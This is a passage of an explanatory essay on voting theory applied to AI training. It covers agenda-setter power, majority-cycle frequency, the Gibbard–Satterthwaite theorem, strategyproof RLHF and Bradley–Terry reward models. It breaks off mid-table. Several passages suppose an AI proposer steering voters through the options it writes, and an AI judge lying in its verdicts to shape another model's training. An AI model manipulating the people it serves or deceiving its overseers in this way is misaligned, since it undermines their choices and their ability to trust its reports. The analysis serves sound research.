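Voters' concern for fairness can protect them only if they can see who gains. In Fiorina and Plott's committees, members could not tell each other how much money they stood to earn, and they often assumed that everyone's payments followed the same scale. The members farthest from the center sometimes pleaded for the group to move toward them. If the others agreed, those members earned considerably more than those who had conceded. An AI proposer could benefit from the same kind of mistake, or could arrange the choices so that nobody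 notices anything unfair, as in the subcommittee experiment. Simulated voters may provide no protection, because they may not care about fairness. Koster and colleagues' virtual players voted based only on their own payouts, so they would never reject a proposal for being unfair to someone else.

Talking to each other can help voters foresee where a series of questions leads, or hold out together for a better offer. The evidence that it does so reliably is weak, because discussion did little to reduce the agenda's influence in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Most vote-trained systems don't face even that resistance, since annotators judge answers separately and never meet.

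Uncertainty about voters' preferences probably restrained Oregon's officials more than it would restrain an AI system. A request $50 too high could lose them an election, and they learned little from each result. A vote-trained system adjusts after every batch of votes and can be trained on simulated voters first. If the simulation is inaccurate, the system may misjudge a real electorate at first, but it can then update on the result much more thoroughly than the school officials did. Uncertainty among voters, however, helps whoever makes the proposal. Oregon voters' apparent ignorance of state aid may have added more to school budgets than the threat of closure did.

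Human setters also didn't use all of their power. The students with a 15-minute limit could have waited until the last moment, but their groups behaved much like those without a deadline. An AI system with its own goal, trained over thousands of such sessions, could learn that waiting gets it better results, and would then wait unless it had a separate reason not to.

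## How often are there majority cycles to exploit?

Oregon's school officials got larger budgets without a majority cycle. But a setter needs one to lead sincere voters through a series of two-way votes to something they would reject in a direct vote against the starting point, or to pick the winner by changing the order in which the same options are voted on. Such cycles are very rare among the parties and candidates in national elections. They may be much more common when a machine writes hundreds of options, or when people are voting on who gets what.

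### A cycle or a missing winner?

The frequency of cycles can mean how often some of the options form a cycle or how often there is no Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four chatbot responses in which the first three form a cycle. The first beats the second with 51% of the vote, the second beats the third with 51%, and the third beats the first with 54%. But the fourth beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51%, so there is a Condorcet winner despite the cycle.

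If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a majority cycle, because every option loses to some other option. If you start at any option and keep moving to one that beats the current one, you will eventually return to an option you have already visited, since the list is finite.

Cycles matter to an agenda setter mostly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one and it is on the ballot, no order of sincere two-way votes can defeat it, so cycles among the other options matter only if somebody keeps it off. A developer who trains a reward model has to worry about any cycle, because the model gives each answer a single score, and A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Liu and colleagues prove that if there are no cycles and no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority.

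### Counts from elections and surveys

By 2010, researchers had checked 265 elections for a Condorcet winner and found none in 25 of them, or about 9%. They had not picked the elections at random, and a cycle is more interesting to publish than its absence, so that rate is probably too high. Van Deemen (2014) reviewed this work in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox* and concluded that the question was still unsettled. Researchers had found hardly any examples in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

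*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reports the largest count so far, covering 253 national elections in 59 countries. It uses surveys in which about 424,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and used the rankings to work out who would win each two-way contest. All 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential elections had a Condorcet winner. The exception was Peru in 2011, which also had one after they reweighted the sample to correct for groups of voters that the survey had underrepresented.

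Cycles among options that the Condorcet winner beat were almost as rare, occurring in four more elections. Only five of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates (0.06%) formed a cycle. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible ways to divide an electorate among the six rankings of three options produce a cycle, which is about a hundred times the rate in these real elections.

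These figures come from ratings rather than ballots, and a person's ratings may not match how they would vote. But Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample 10,000 times, and in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained a cycle. Modest errors in the ratings seem unlikely to change that result.

Although cycles are rare, a Condorcet winner can still lose. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61% of elections. In Mexico in 2000, the survey implies that Vicente Fox, who won the presidency, would have lost a two-way vote to each of the other candidates. By the definition in the first section, a system can exploit a vote by beating a Condorcet winner, which doesn't require a cycle but does require a suitable voting rule or a short ballot.

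### Why elections have so few

Suppose three parties sit on a left-right scale and nobody ranks the middle party last. Anyone who prefers the left party to the middle one must then rank the right party last, so they also prefer the left party to the right one. If the left party beats the middle party, it also beats the right party. The same argument works for the right party. If neither beats the middle party, the middle party is the Condorcet winner. So there is no cycle, however many people vote.

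Real voters break this pattern fairly often without producing cycles. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 sat between GroenLinks on the left and the VVD on the right. Among the survey's respondents, D66 narrowly beat the VVD, 342 to 327, and the VVD narrowly beat GroenLinks, 376 to 368. A cycle would have required both results to flip while D66 kept its lead over GroenLinks. Leaving ties aside, any voter who helps to flip one result hinders the other flip, except those who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD and the VVD to D66. These voters made up about 5% of the sample.

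Barbaro and Kurella found that left-right distance alone explained about half of the variation in ratings, and that describing most elections took two or three dimensions. The chaos theorems apply in two or more dimensions, so something other than a single left-right dimension must be preventing cycles.

How often majority cycles occur depends partly on whether voters choose among a few fixed options. When voters judge by distance, one option can beat another only if it is at most 2*r* farther from the center of the yolk, where *r* is the yolk's radius. If the candidates' distances from the center all differ by more than that, the closer candidate wins every contest, so there is no cycle. With *r* = 0.175, the average for several hundred random voters in a square 10 units wide, a cycle requires two candidates whose distances differ by 0.35 or less. Nine parties may not include such a pair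 in positions that produce a cycle, but an agenda setter who can propose any point in the square can create one at any time. Barbaro and Kurella's result is therefore strong evidence about elections but weak evidence about a process in which somebody can keep adding options.

### Riker, Mackie and the Powell amendment

The political scientist William Riker thought cycles mattered a great deal in politics. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that politicians who are losing on one issue can break up the majority by introducing another, and that we therefore can't infer what the people want from election results or laws. One of his main examples was a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to help pay for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment that would deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment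 and then rejected the amended bill.

Riker argued that the bill would have passed without the amendment, and that some Republicans who opposed federal aid voted for the amendment because it would turn southern Democrats against the bill. If he was right, the majority votes formed a cycle: the original bill would have beaten the status quo, the status quo beat the amended bill, and the amended bill beat the original.

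The House held only two of those three votes. It never chose between the original bill and no bill, and without that vote several stories fit the record equally well. Take an invented chamber of 100 members. Forty want both aid and the amendment. Thirty southern members vote against the amendment and against the amended bill. Thirty opponents of aid vote for the amendment and then against the bill. The amendment passes 70–30 and the amended bill fails 40–60, whichever of these is true:

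| Southern members' ranking | Aid opponents' ranking | What the majority preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no bill, amended | No bill, amended, original | A cycle |
| Original, no bill, amended | No bill, original, amended | The original bill beats both others |
| No bill, original, amended | Either of the above | No bill beats both others |

If the opponents voted for the amendment strategically, as Riker thought, the case looks most like the second row. The cycle is then only in the votes, not in the preferences. The opponents still defeated a Condorcet winner, so this would be a good example of manipulation but a poor example of a cycle. In the third row, the amendment made no difference.

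In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's examples and argued that the evidence for cycles in them does not hold up, mainly because of how Riker had reconstructed preferences that nobody recorded. In Riker's defense, the usual records would hide a cycle if there were one, since a plurality ballot gives only a first choice and a legislature rarely votes on every pair of options. Survey data largely undercut this defense for national elections. For bills, where a member can add a provision to split the other side, the records support neither the claim that cycles are common nor the claim that they never happen. Mackie is more convincing about the examples, but Riker's warning about added issues does not depend on them.

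### When a machine writes the options

A language model can write a hundred answers to a question as easily as three. A hundred answers contain 161,700 sets of three, compared with 84 for nine parties. Liu and colleagues calculated how the number of answers affects the chance of a cycle, assuming that people's rankings follow the Luce model.

In this model, every response has a positive weight. Each labeler (a person who judges the responses) ranks the responses by drawing a first choice at random, with probability proportional to weight, then a second choice from those that remain in the same way, and so on. Labelers draw independently. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. Liu and colleagues also assume that the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, so no response is overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest.

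With *n* responses and a fixed number *m* of labelers, at least three, they prove two results:

- The chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive numbers that don't depend on *n*. It approaches certainty exponentially fast as responses are added.
- The chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly like *n*^(1 − *m*/⌈*m*/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ⌈*m*/2⌉ is half the number of labelers, rounded up. For three labelers this is 1/√*n*, and for five it is *n*^(−2/3).

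The first result is easy to see with three labelers and equal weights. Any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. We can split 99 responses into 33 separate trios. These trios are independent, so the chance that none of them is a cycle is (17/18)^33, or about 15%. With 300 responses split into 100 trios, the chance is about 0.3%. The true chance of having no cycles is even lower, because many other trios could also form cycles.

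A rough calculation also gives 1/√*n*. Suppose three lists each rank the same 100 responses. A response wins only if no rival ranks above it on two of the three lists. If a response is tenth on every list, a given rival has about a 1 in 10 chance of ranking above it on any one list, and so about a 1 in 100 chance of doing so on any particular two. With 99 rivals, that makes about one expected defeat for each pair of lists. So a winner has to be in roughly the top ten on all three lists. Each response has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, so the chance that one of the 100 wins is about 1 in 10, or 1/√100.

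Cycles become nearly certain only as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) mistakenly describes the result as if this happened as the number of labelers grows. For a fixed list of responses with different weights, adding labelers makes cycles disappear. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of all possible labelers prefer it, and so will a majority of a large enough panel. Liu and colleagues also prove that there is a Condorcet winner whenever preferences follow a single set of scores in this way.

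Under the theorem's assumptions, the population as a whole has no majority cycle unless the weights are tied. Cycles arise by chance when only a few people are asked. For any given draft, a system that wrote hundreds of drafts and tested them on the same three people could find another that beats it, but a larger panel would show that the win was due to the small sample. If the developer can't enlarge the panel, one response to a cycle is a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other choice beats on average, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

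The theorem is also about very long lists. For three labelers, Liu and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of a winner contains the factor (2r)^6, where r is the ratio of the largest allowed weight to the smallest. If r is 10, the factor is 64 million, and the bound guarantees nothing for a list of any practical length. The real chance may fall at much shorter lengths, but the theorem doesn't establish where.

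### Do labelers rank independently?

Liu and colleagues relax the independence assumption a little. A Condorcet winner still becomes unlikely on long lists when some labelers have arbitrary or even coordinated rankings, as long as enough of the others follow the model. Up to 49 of 101 labelers may depart from the model, but only one of five and none of three.

The limit is needed because some groups of labelers produce no majority cycles, however many responses there are. If two of three labelers have the same ranking, their first choice wins every vote. Labelers who follow the same detailed guidelines could come close to this. There are also no cycles if the labelers all judge responses by position on one scale, such as from cautious to bold, and like a response less the farther it is from their ideal.

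The Luce model can't describe even a simple electorate of that kind. Suppose half the voters rank three parties left, middle, right, and the other half rank them right, middle, left. In the Luce model, a party's chance of coming first is proportional to its weight. The left and right parties each come first half the time, so their weights must be equal, and the middle party never comes first, so its weight must be close to zero. With those weights, the middle party would almost always come last, but none of these voters rank it last. Many political questions have a compromise option between two camps like this.

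Machine-written options break the Luce model in another way, because many of them are near-copies. Under that model, how much a labeler likes one draft is independent of how much she likes a lightly edited version of it. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested a related prediction on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same language model were 1.37 times as decisive as a single score per language model predicts. People seem to judge near-copies by the few details that differ. A small panel would then agree about close variants more often than the Luce model predicts, which should mean fewer accidental cycles among them. Cycles could still occur among drafts that take different approaches.

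The theorem is best read as a warning about small panels and long lists, and the Habermas machine has both. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the machine samples 16 drafts for each statement it keeps, and the group members then rank four of those statements. If five people ranked four statements at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 14% of the time. Real groups don't rank at random, so the true figure is probably lower. The machine's voting rule can also settle a cycle when one occurs.

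### People's votes on AI answers

Chatbot Arena is the main source of human votes on AI output, and the few cycles in it are among models ranked far from the top. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three low-ranked models in an early set of 33,000 conversations. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection from the Arena data, although the models did not form a complete, consistent order.

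A more sensitive test uses the size of the majorities. If 60% of voters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, a single score for each model predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. If the real figure is 55%, no set of scores fits all three results, although A still wins and there is no majority cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured this misfit in 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models. It made up 4.2% of the variation in the margins, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone (*p* = 0.008). So the inconsistency is probably real but small, and the 4.2% isn't a rate of majority cycles.

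Xing's explanation is that people notice some differences between answers more easily than others. A large but hidden difference, such as a subtle error, can produce a nearly even vote. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Xing also points out that combining votes from different people and prompts can create the same pattern.

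All of these results compare models across many prompts, but a vote-trained system competes on one prompt at a time. The Arena's data can't show how often a panel's votes would form a cycle on a single prompt, because each user judges a pair of answers to their own prompt. To measure that rate, researchers would have to ask the same group to compare at least three answers to the same prompt, and publish the votes on each pair, not just a winner. Artificial data can't provide this rate. For example, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, train on cyclic preferences that they built by comparing answers on different criteria, so the number of cycles depends on how they built the data.

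### AI judges

Many developers use language models instead of people to compare answers, and a single model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Majority votes can form such a cycle even when every voter is consistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from trios of chatbots, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three chatbots were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

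Both judges are several generations old, and newer ones are probably more consistent. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, but as with the Arena, averaging can hide cycles on individual questions.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, review several such studies and report that inconsistency is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse for weaker judges. They distinguish contradictions within one set of comparisons from changes in the rankings when a judge repeats the task. In their tests on homeless services and emergency-room triage, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed the least between runs.

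Training a system on an AI judge's verdicts is risky if the judge makes the same circular choices every time. The system can't learn much from random contradictions, but it can learn a stable one. If the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a system that knows which rival it will face can always win. Twenty personas played by one model, as in El and Zou's experiment, may share the same circular preferences, and their majority would then repeat them.

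### Dividing things and judging things

When people divide something, one person can get more only if someone else gets less. This is why the earlier coin examples had no Condorcet winner, and adding voters does not create one.

Questions with a shared standard behave differently. Suppose annotators are judging which answer to a factual question is more accurate. They judge each pair separately, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better answer. With three annotators per pair, the majority is right 65% of the time, and three answers form a cycle about 23% of the time. With 101 annotators per pair, the majority is right about 98% of the time and the cycle rate falls to about 2%. These cycles come from mistakes, and more independent votes remove them. (If the annotators all miss the same hidden error, more votes only make the wrong answer win more reliably.)

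Most policy questions combine shared goals with disputes over who benefits. People may largely agree about what makes a good hospital and still disagree about which town should get it. Restricting the options can remove much of the dispute over who benefits. Koster and colleagues found no cycles among their nine rules for sharing money, and none of those rules could single out a player. A system that writes whole policy packages usually has no such restriction. It can add a benefit for one town to a hospital plan and a different benefit to the next version, creating cycles on a question that previously had a clear majority answer.

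## What does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem say about this, and what does it leave out?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the best-known theorem about manipulating elections, concerns voters who lie on their ballots. Gibbard proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. People often cite it as proof that voters can game every voting rule. It applies to the people whose judgments train the system, but it doesn't settle whether the system itself can exploit the voting rule, because the system writes the options and casts no ballot.

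### The theorem

The theorem covers rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and pick one winner without using chance. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other ballots are. If voters may have any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which the same voter always gets their first choice.

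The three voters from the first section, who rank the policies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, show how a voter can gain by lying. Suppose a program reads their ballots, compares A with B, and then compares the winner with C. If everyone is honest, A beats B and then loses to C, which is voter 1's last choice. If voter 1 submits B, A, C instead, B beats A and then C, so he gets his second choice.

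The theorem guarantees that every non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible winners has at least one case like this. It doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Why only dictatorships survive

The argument is easiest to follow with two voters and three options. If voter 2's ballot is fixed, voter 1's "menu" is the set of options she could get by changing her own ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, her honest ballot must give her the best option on the menu, since otherwise she could do better by submitting a different one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI training and traces it to Barberà and Peleg (1990).

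The argument also uses the fact that if a rule is strategyproof and every option can win under it, the rule never picks an option that both voters rank below some other option. Suppose voter 2 submits the ranking A, B, C. The menu must include A, because A wins if voter 1 also ranks it first. The menu can't be just A and C, because then C would win if voter 1 ranked the options B, C, A, even though both voters prefer B to C.

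To rule out a menu of just A and B, suppose voter 1 has that menu when voter 2 submits A, B, C. If voter 1 submits C, B, A, she gets B. Now let voter 2 switch to A, C, B. B can't win, because both ballots rank C above it. A can't win either, because then a voter 2 whose honest ranking is A, B, C would gain by switching. So C wins, and must be on voter 1's menu when voter 2 submits A, C, B. Now suppose voter 1 submits C, A, B and voter 2's honest ranking is A, C, B. If voter 2 votes honestly, C wins. Submitting A, B, C instead would limit voter 1's menu to A and B, so A would win. Voter 2 gains by lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

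The menu therefore contains either voter 2's first choice alone or all three options. A similar argument shows that which of these it contains can't depend on voter 2's ballot, because voter 2 would otherwise sometimes gain by switching to a ballot that leaves voter 1 no choice. So either the menu always contains only voter 2's first choice, which makes voter 2 a dictator, or it always contains all three options, which makes voter 1 a dictator.

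### Voters who can't lie and proposers who can still steer

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about a voter who casts a dishonest ballot over a fixed list of options. It leaves out the agenda setter, who changes the list or the order of votes while every voter stays honest. A rule that prevents the first kind of manipulation can still allow the second. For example, a majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but an agenda setter can steer a sequence of such votes to almost any outcome.

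Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes another rule that separates the two. Everyone submits a ranking, two options are drawn at random, and the one that more voters rank above the other wins. A false ranking can only hurt the voter, because the only change it can make is to give their vote to the option they like less.

With the three voters above, A, B and C each win a third of the time. If someone adds policy D, which everyone ranks directly below C, there are six possible pairs. A wins only against B, and D wins only against A, so each wins a sixth of the time. No voter can gain by lying under this rule, but whoever added D has moved half of A's chance of winning to a policy that everyone likes less than C.

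### The theorem about which options stand

*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) does cover changes to the list of options, because its candidates decide whether to stand. Its theorem assumes at least three potential candidates, voters who may rank them in any order, and a rule that picks one winner from the candidates who stand, using only how voters rank those candidates. It also assumes that a candidate wins if every voter ranks her first among those standing.

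They call a rule candidate stable if, when everyone stands, no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing. Only dictatorships meet this condition. In the example above, C wins when the program compares A with B first, but if A withdraws, B faces C and wins. If A prefers B to C, she can therefore get a better result by withdrawing. Eraslan and McLennan's *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures* extended the framework to rules that can return several winners and to voters who are indifferent between some candidates.

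This is much closer to the position of a system that writes the options. When the Habermas machine samples 16 drafts and keeps one, it withdraws the other 15. The theorem implies that no non-dictatorial voting rule can make every such decision harmless.

If a voting rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, a loser's withdrawal doesn't change the result in those cases, because the winner still beats every remaining option. Under such a rule, a loser's withdrawal can matter only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is very rare in national elections but may be common with small panels and long lists of drafts. But a proposer can also leave out the Condorcet winner itself. Candidate stability doesn't protect against that, since it concerns only the withdrawal of losers.

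An earlier draft, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998), uses the four-policy example from the first section to show how bad the result can be. Suppose the policies are candidates, D faces B, the winner faces A, and C comes last if it stands. Voters look ahead, so without C they know that B would lose to A. The first vote is then really between D and A, and D wins. If C stands, B wins, because it is the only one of the other three that a majority prefers to C. If candidates A and C both prefer D to B, then A stands, C stays out, and D wins, although every voter prefers C to D. A proposer who controls the whole list can produce the same result without C's cooperation.

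### Escaping through a single scale

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. Many rankings are impossible if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from their ideal on either side. For example, no voter can then rank the middle of three options last.

Choosing the median of the voters' reported ideal points is then strategyproof. If the ideals are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9, the result is 4. The voter at 8 wants a higher result, but reporting 900 leaves the median at 4, and reporting 2 lowers it to 3. If the rule used the average instead, honest reports would give 5, and she could get exactly 8 by reporting 23.

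Hervé Moulin analyzed a family of such median rules in 1980. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) note in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that when preferences are single-peaked, any strategyproof rule also prevents groups from gaining by lying together. But an agenda setter who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can still leave the median voter's preferred option off the ballot, as Oregon's school officials could.

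### Escaping through chance

Gibbard proved in 1977 that even when voting rules can use chance, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. One kind depends on only one voter's ballot, and the other only chooses between two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must never pick one that everyone ranks below another, the only strategyproof rule left is random dictatorship, which picks a voter by lot and selects that voter's first choice. The odds can differ between voters but can't depend on the ballots.

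The investment game settled votes with the equal-odds version of the lottery, which Koster and colleagues say left "no opportunity to vote strategically".

Gibbard called his own examples unattractive and did not recommend these lotteries. A random dictator ignores compromises that everyone would accept. He proved that a strategyproof rule for three or more options must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never chooses a lottery that everyone likes less than some other lottery.

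### Labelers who shade their votes

Annotators can have the same reasons to lie as voters, even though each comparison involves only two chatbot answers. If an annotator's verdict decided only which of those answers won, she would have no reason to lie. But developers combine thousands of verdicts to choose one model out of a great many possible ones. Halpern and colleagues write that when annotators disagree, fitting a reward model "becomes a form of preference aggregation".

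*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers. The training method learns how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, then picks the answer with the highest total value. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Answer *a* scores 0.5 on both. Answer *b* scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Labeler 1 values only detail, and labeler 2 values only warmth.

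If both labelers report honestly, *a* has a total value of 1 and *b* has 0.75, so the method picks *a*, and labeler 1 gets 0.5. Suppose labeler 1 instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail. His reported value for *a* drops to 0, which lowers its total to 0.5, so the method picks *b*. Labeler 1 then gets 0.75, and labeler 2 gets 0.

In a more extreme example, one labeler makes the result almost worthless to everyone by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values and that only the bad answer has. This works because the method lets one person report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A developer could block this attack by giving each person's reports the same total weight, though the detail-and-warmth example shows how smaller lies can benefit the labeler who tells them.

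### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, any strategyproof training method can do *k* times worse than the best model, where *k* is the number of labelers. They turn an election into a training task with one prompt and one answer per candidate. A strategyproof training method for that task would also be a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard's theorems severely limit what such a rule can do.

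Suppose each of 100 labelers has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that labeler. They all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them, and other answers are worth almost nothing. A random dictatorship, which picks a randomly chosen labeler's favorite, gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 99. This is a worst case, since random dictatorship does much better when most labelers have the same favorite.

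To avoid this problem, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeler's values separately and training the model on the median value for each feature, with a margin for estimation error. Exaggerating then has little effect, just as reporting 900 did on the line. Labelers may still gain slightly because the estimates are noisy, but the limit on that gain halves when each person provides four times as many labels.

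The guarantee assumes that the model can change each feature without affecting the others, which is often unrealistic because a more detailed answer is usually longer. The proof that the method approaches the best average result also assumes that the median and the average are nearly equal when there are many labelers, but they can be far apart if opinions are lopsided. If 60% of labelers give a feature a value of +1 and 40% give it −3, the median is +1 but the average is −0.6. The method will then promote a feature that does more harm than good, however many people label the data.

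Wojtowicz and colleagues study which rules would be strategyproof if people reported their preferences directly, so that the preferences didn't have to be estimated. Random dictatorship is one, and they prove that a single model can reproduce its effects on average. Another is to hold a separate vote on each choice the deployed model will face, counting only which side each person is on. This is strategyproof if people's preferences on one choice don't depend on the others.

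Separate votes can produce a package that would lose a majority vote to another available option, even though nobody can gain by lying. In the earlier example, that package is building both the library and the swimming pool.

A similar impossibility usually holds when the vote produces a complete ranking of the answers, as a reward model's scores do, instead of a single winner. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves this for voters who want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. With five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four, no strategyproof method both treats voters equally and respects their unanimous preferences. The proof relies on a computer search, and a proof-checking program has verified the result.

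### How much does a lie buy?

Even if some lie always pays, it may not pay much. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure the gain in votes. They ask how many extra honest copies of a ballot it would take, in the worst case, to do as much for the voter as her best lie. With *m* options and *n* voters, they find:

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Honest votes a lie can be worth |
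|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it | *m* − 2 |
| Plurality | Most first choices | (*n* − 1)/2, rounded up |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first choices | *n* − 1 |
| Majoritarian rules | Use only which option wins each two-way contest | At least *n* − 2 |

In one example, 13 voters rank four options. Under the Borda count, D leads C by 27 points to 26. A voter whose honest ranking is A, B, C, D gives C one point. If she moves C to the top, it gets three points and wins 28–27. Two more honest copies of her ballot would have given C and D the same scores. Under instant runoff, the same lie also elects C, but she would need 12 more honest copies to be sure of doing as well. With 1,001 voters and four options, a lie can still be worth only two honest votes under the Borda count, compared with 1,000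 under instant runoff.

Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every option win can guarantee a figure below *m* − 2 for every number of voters. By this measure, the Borda count is as good as such a rule can be when voters greatly outnumber options.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests nearly the opposite, replacing the Borda-like averaging in current training with less manipulable rules, such as those that elect the Condorcet winner. The two positions may be compatible, because Berker and colleagues measure the largest possible gain, not how often a voter can find one. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information, and found the Borda count comparatively easy to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively hard. The Borda count may therefore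 give voters more chances to gain by lying, but a smaller gain each time. For a developer with thousands of independent annotators, the small size of each gain probably matters more.

Labelers also rarely see one another's labels, so they may not know which lie would help them. Arribillaga and colleagues study lies that a group can recognize as promising by knowing only which outcomes are possible after it casts each set of ballots. Under any rule that always elects an option ranked first by more than half of the voters, no group smaller than half has such a lie. To find a promising lie, a smaller group would need some idea of how the others vote, which it might get from published preference data.

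### Do language models vote strategically?

Language models now act as judges and simulated voters, so they could misreport their preferences too. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether models can get a better result by doing so. The test consists of 600 elections under five voting rules. Each election has five voters and three to five options. The model receives its own assigned ranking, the other four ballots and the voting rule. In half of the elections, at least one false ballot would get the model a better result. A program finds these ballots by trying every possible one, at most 120 per election.

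Some prompts tell the model to vote honestly or remind it that honesty matters, and others tell it to get the best result it can. Comparing them would show whether the model refrains from lying when it can find a lie that would get it a better result.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the test but no results from language models, and they found no peer-reviewed study of how often language models succeed at this task. They report that in elections where a better result is possible, a randomly chosen ballot gets one 22% of the time, so a model would have to beat that rate to show any skill.

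A model that can run code could probably work out how to misreport, since it can check all 120 ballots just as the program does. For training, the more important unknown is whether a model would misreport without being told to. A judge gains nothing by lying if its verdict affects only the two answers in front of it, but a judge with a goal of its own could gain if it knew that developers would use its verdicts to train another model. Its lies would be hard to spot one at a time, because a single false verdict can look like an ordinary difference in taste.

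## Which voting rule does training on human preferences apply, and can the choice of options tilt it?

Even if every annotator answers honestly, developers still have to combine the answers, and the usual method is not majority rule. Suppose five annotators compare three chatbot answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each rival:

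| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Option A beats both rivals by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest average vote share, because it loses to A by only one vote and beats C unanimously. A standard reward model gives B the top score.

### Why a reward model ranks answers by average wins

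The most common reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers *y* and *z* have scores *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*), the model predicts that a share σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) of people prefer *y* to *z*, where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Halpern and colleagues work out which ranking the model produces under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and the ability to give each answer any score.

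Fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimize a penalty for wrong predictions. If a share *P* of people prefer *y* to *z*, the penalty for that pair is −*P* log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − (1 − *P*) log σ(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*)). As *r*(*y*) rises, the penalty changes at a rate of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*, the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, these errors sum to zero across all of *y*'s rivals, so the model gets each answer's average win rate exactly right, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

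Let *f*(*t*) be the average win rate that the model predicts for an answer with score *t*, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie. This function rises with *t* and is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The average win rate is the Borda score, so the reward model ranks answers by Borda score. The identity behind this result appears in Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments.

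In the example, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A a score of 1.24 and B a score of 1.55:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
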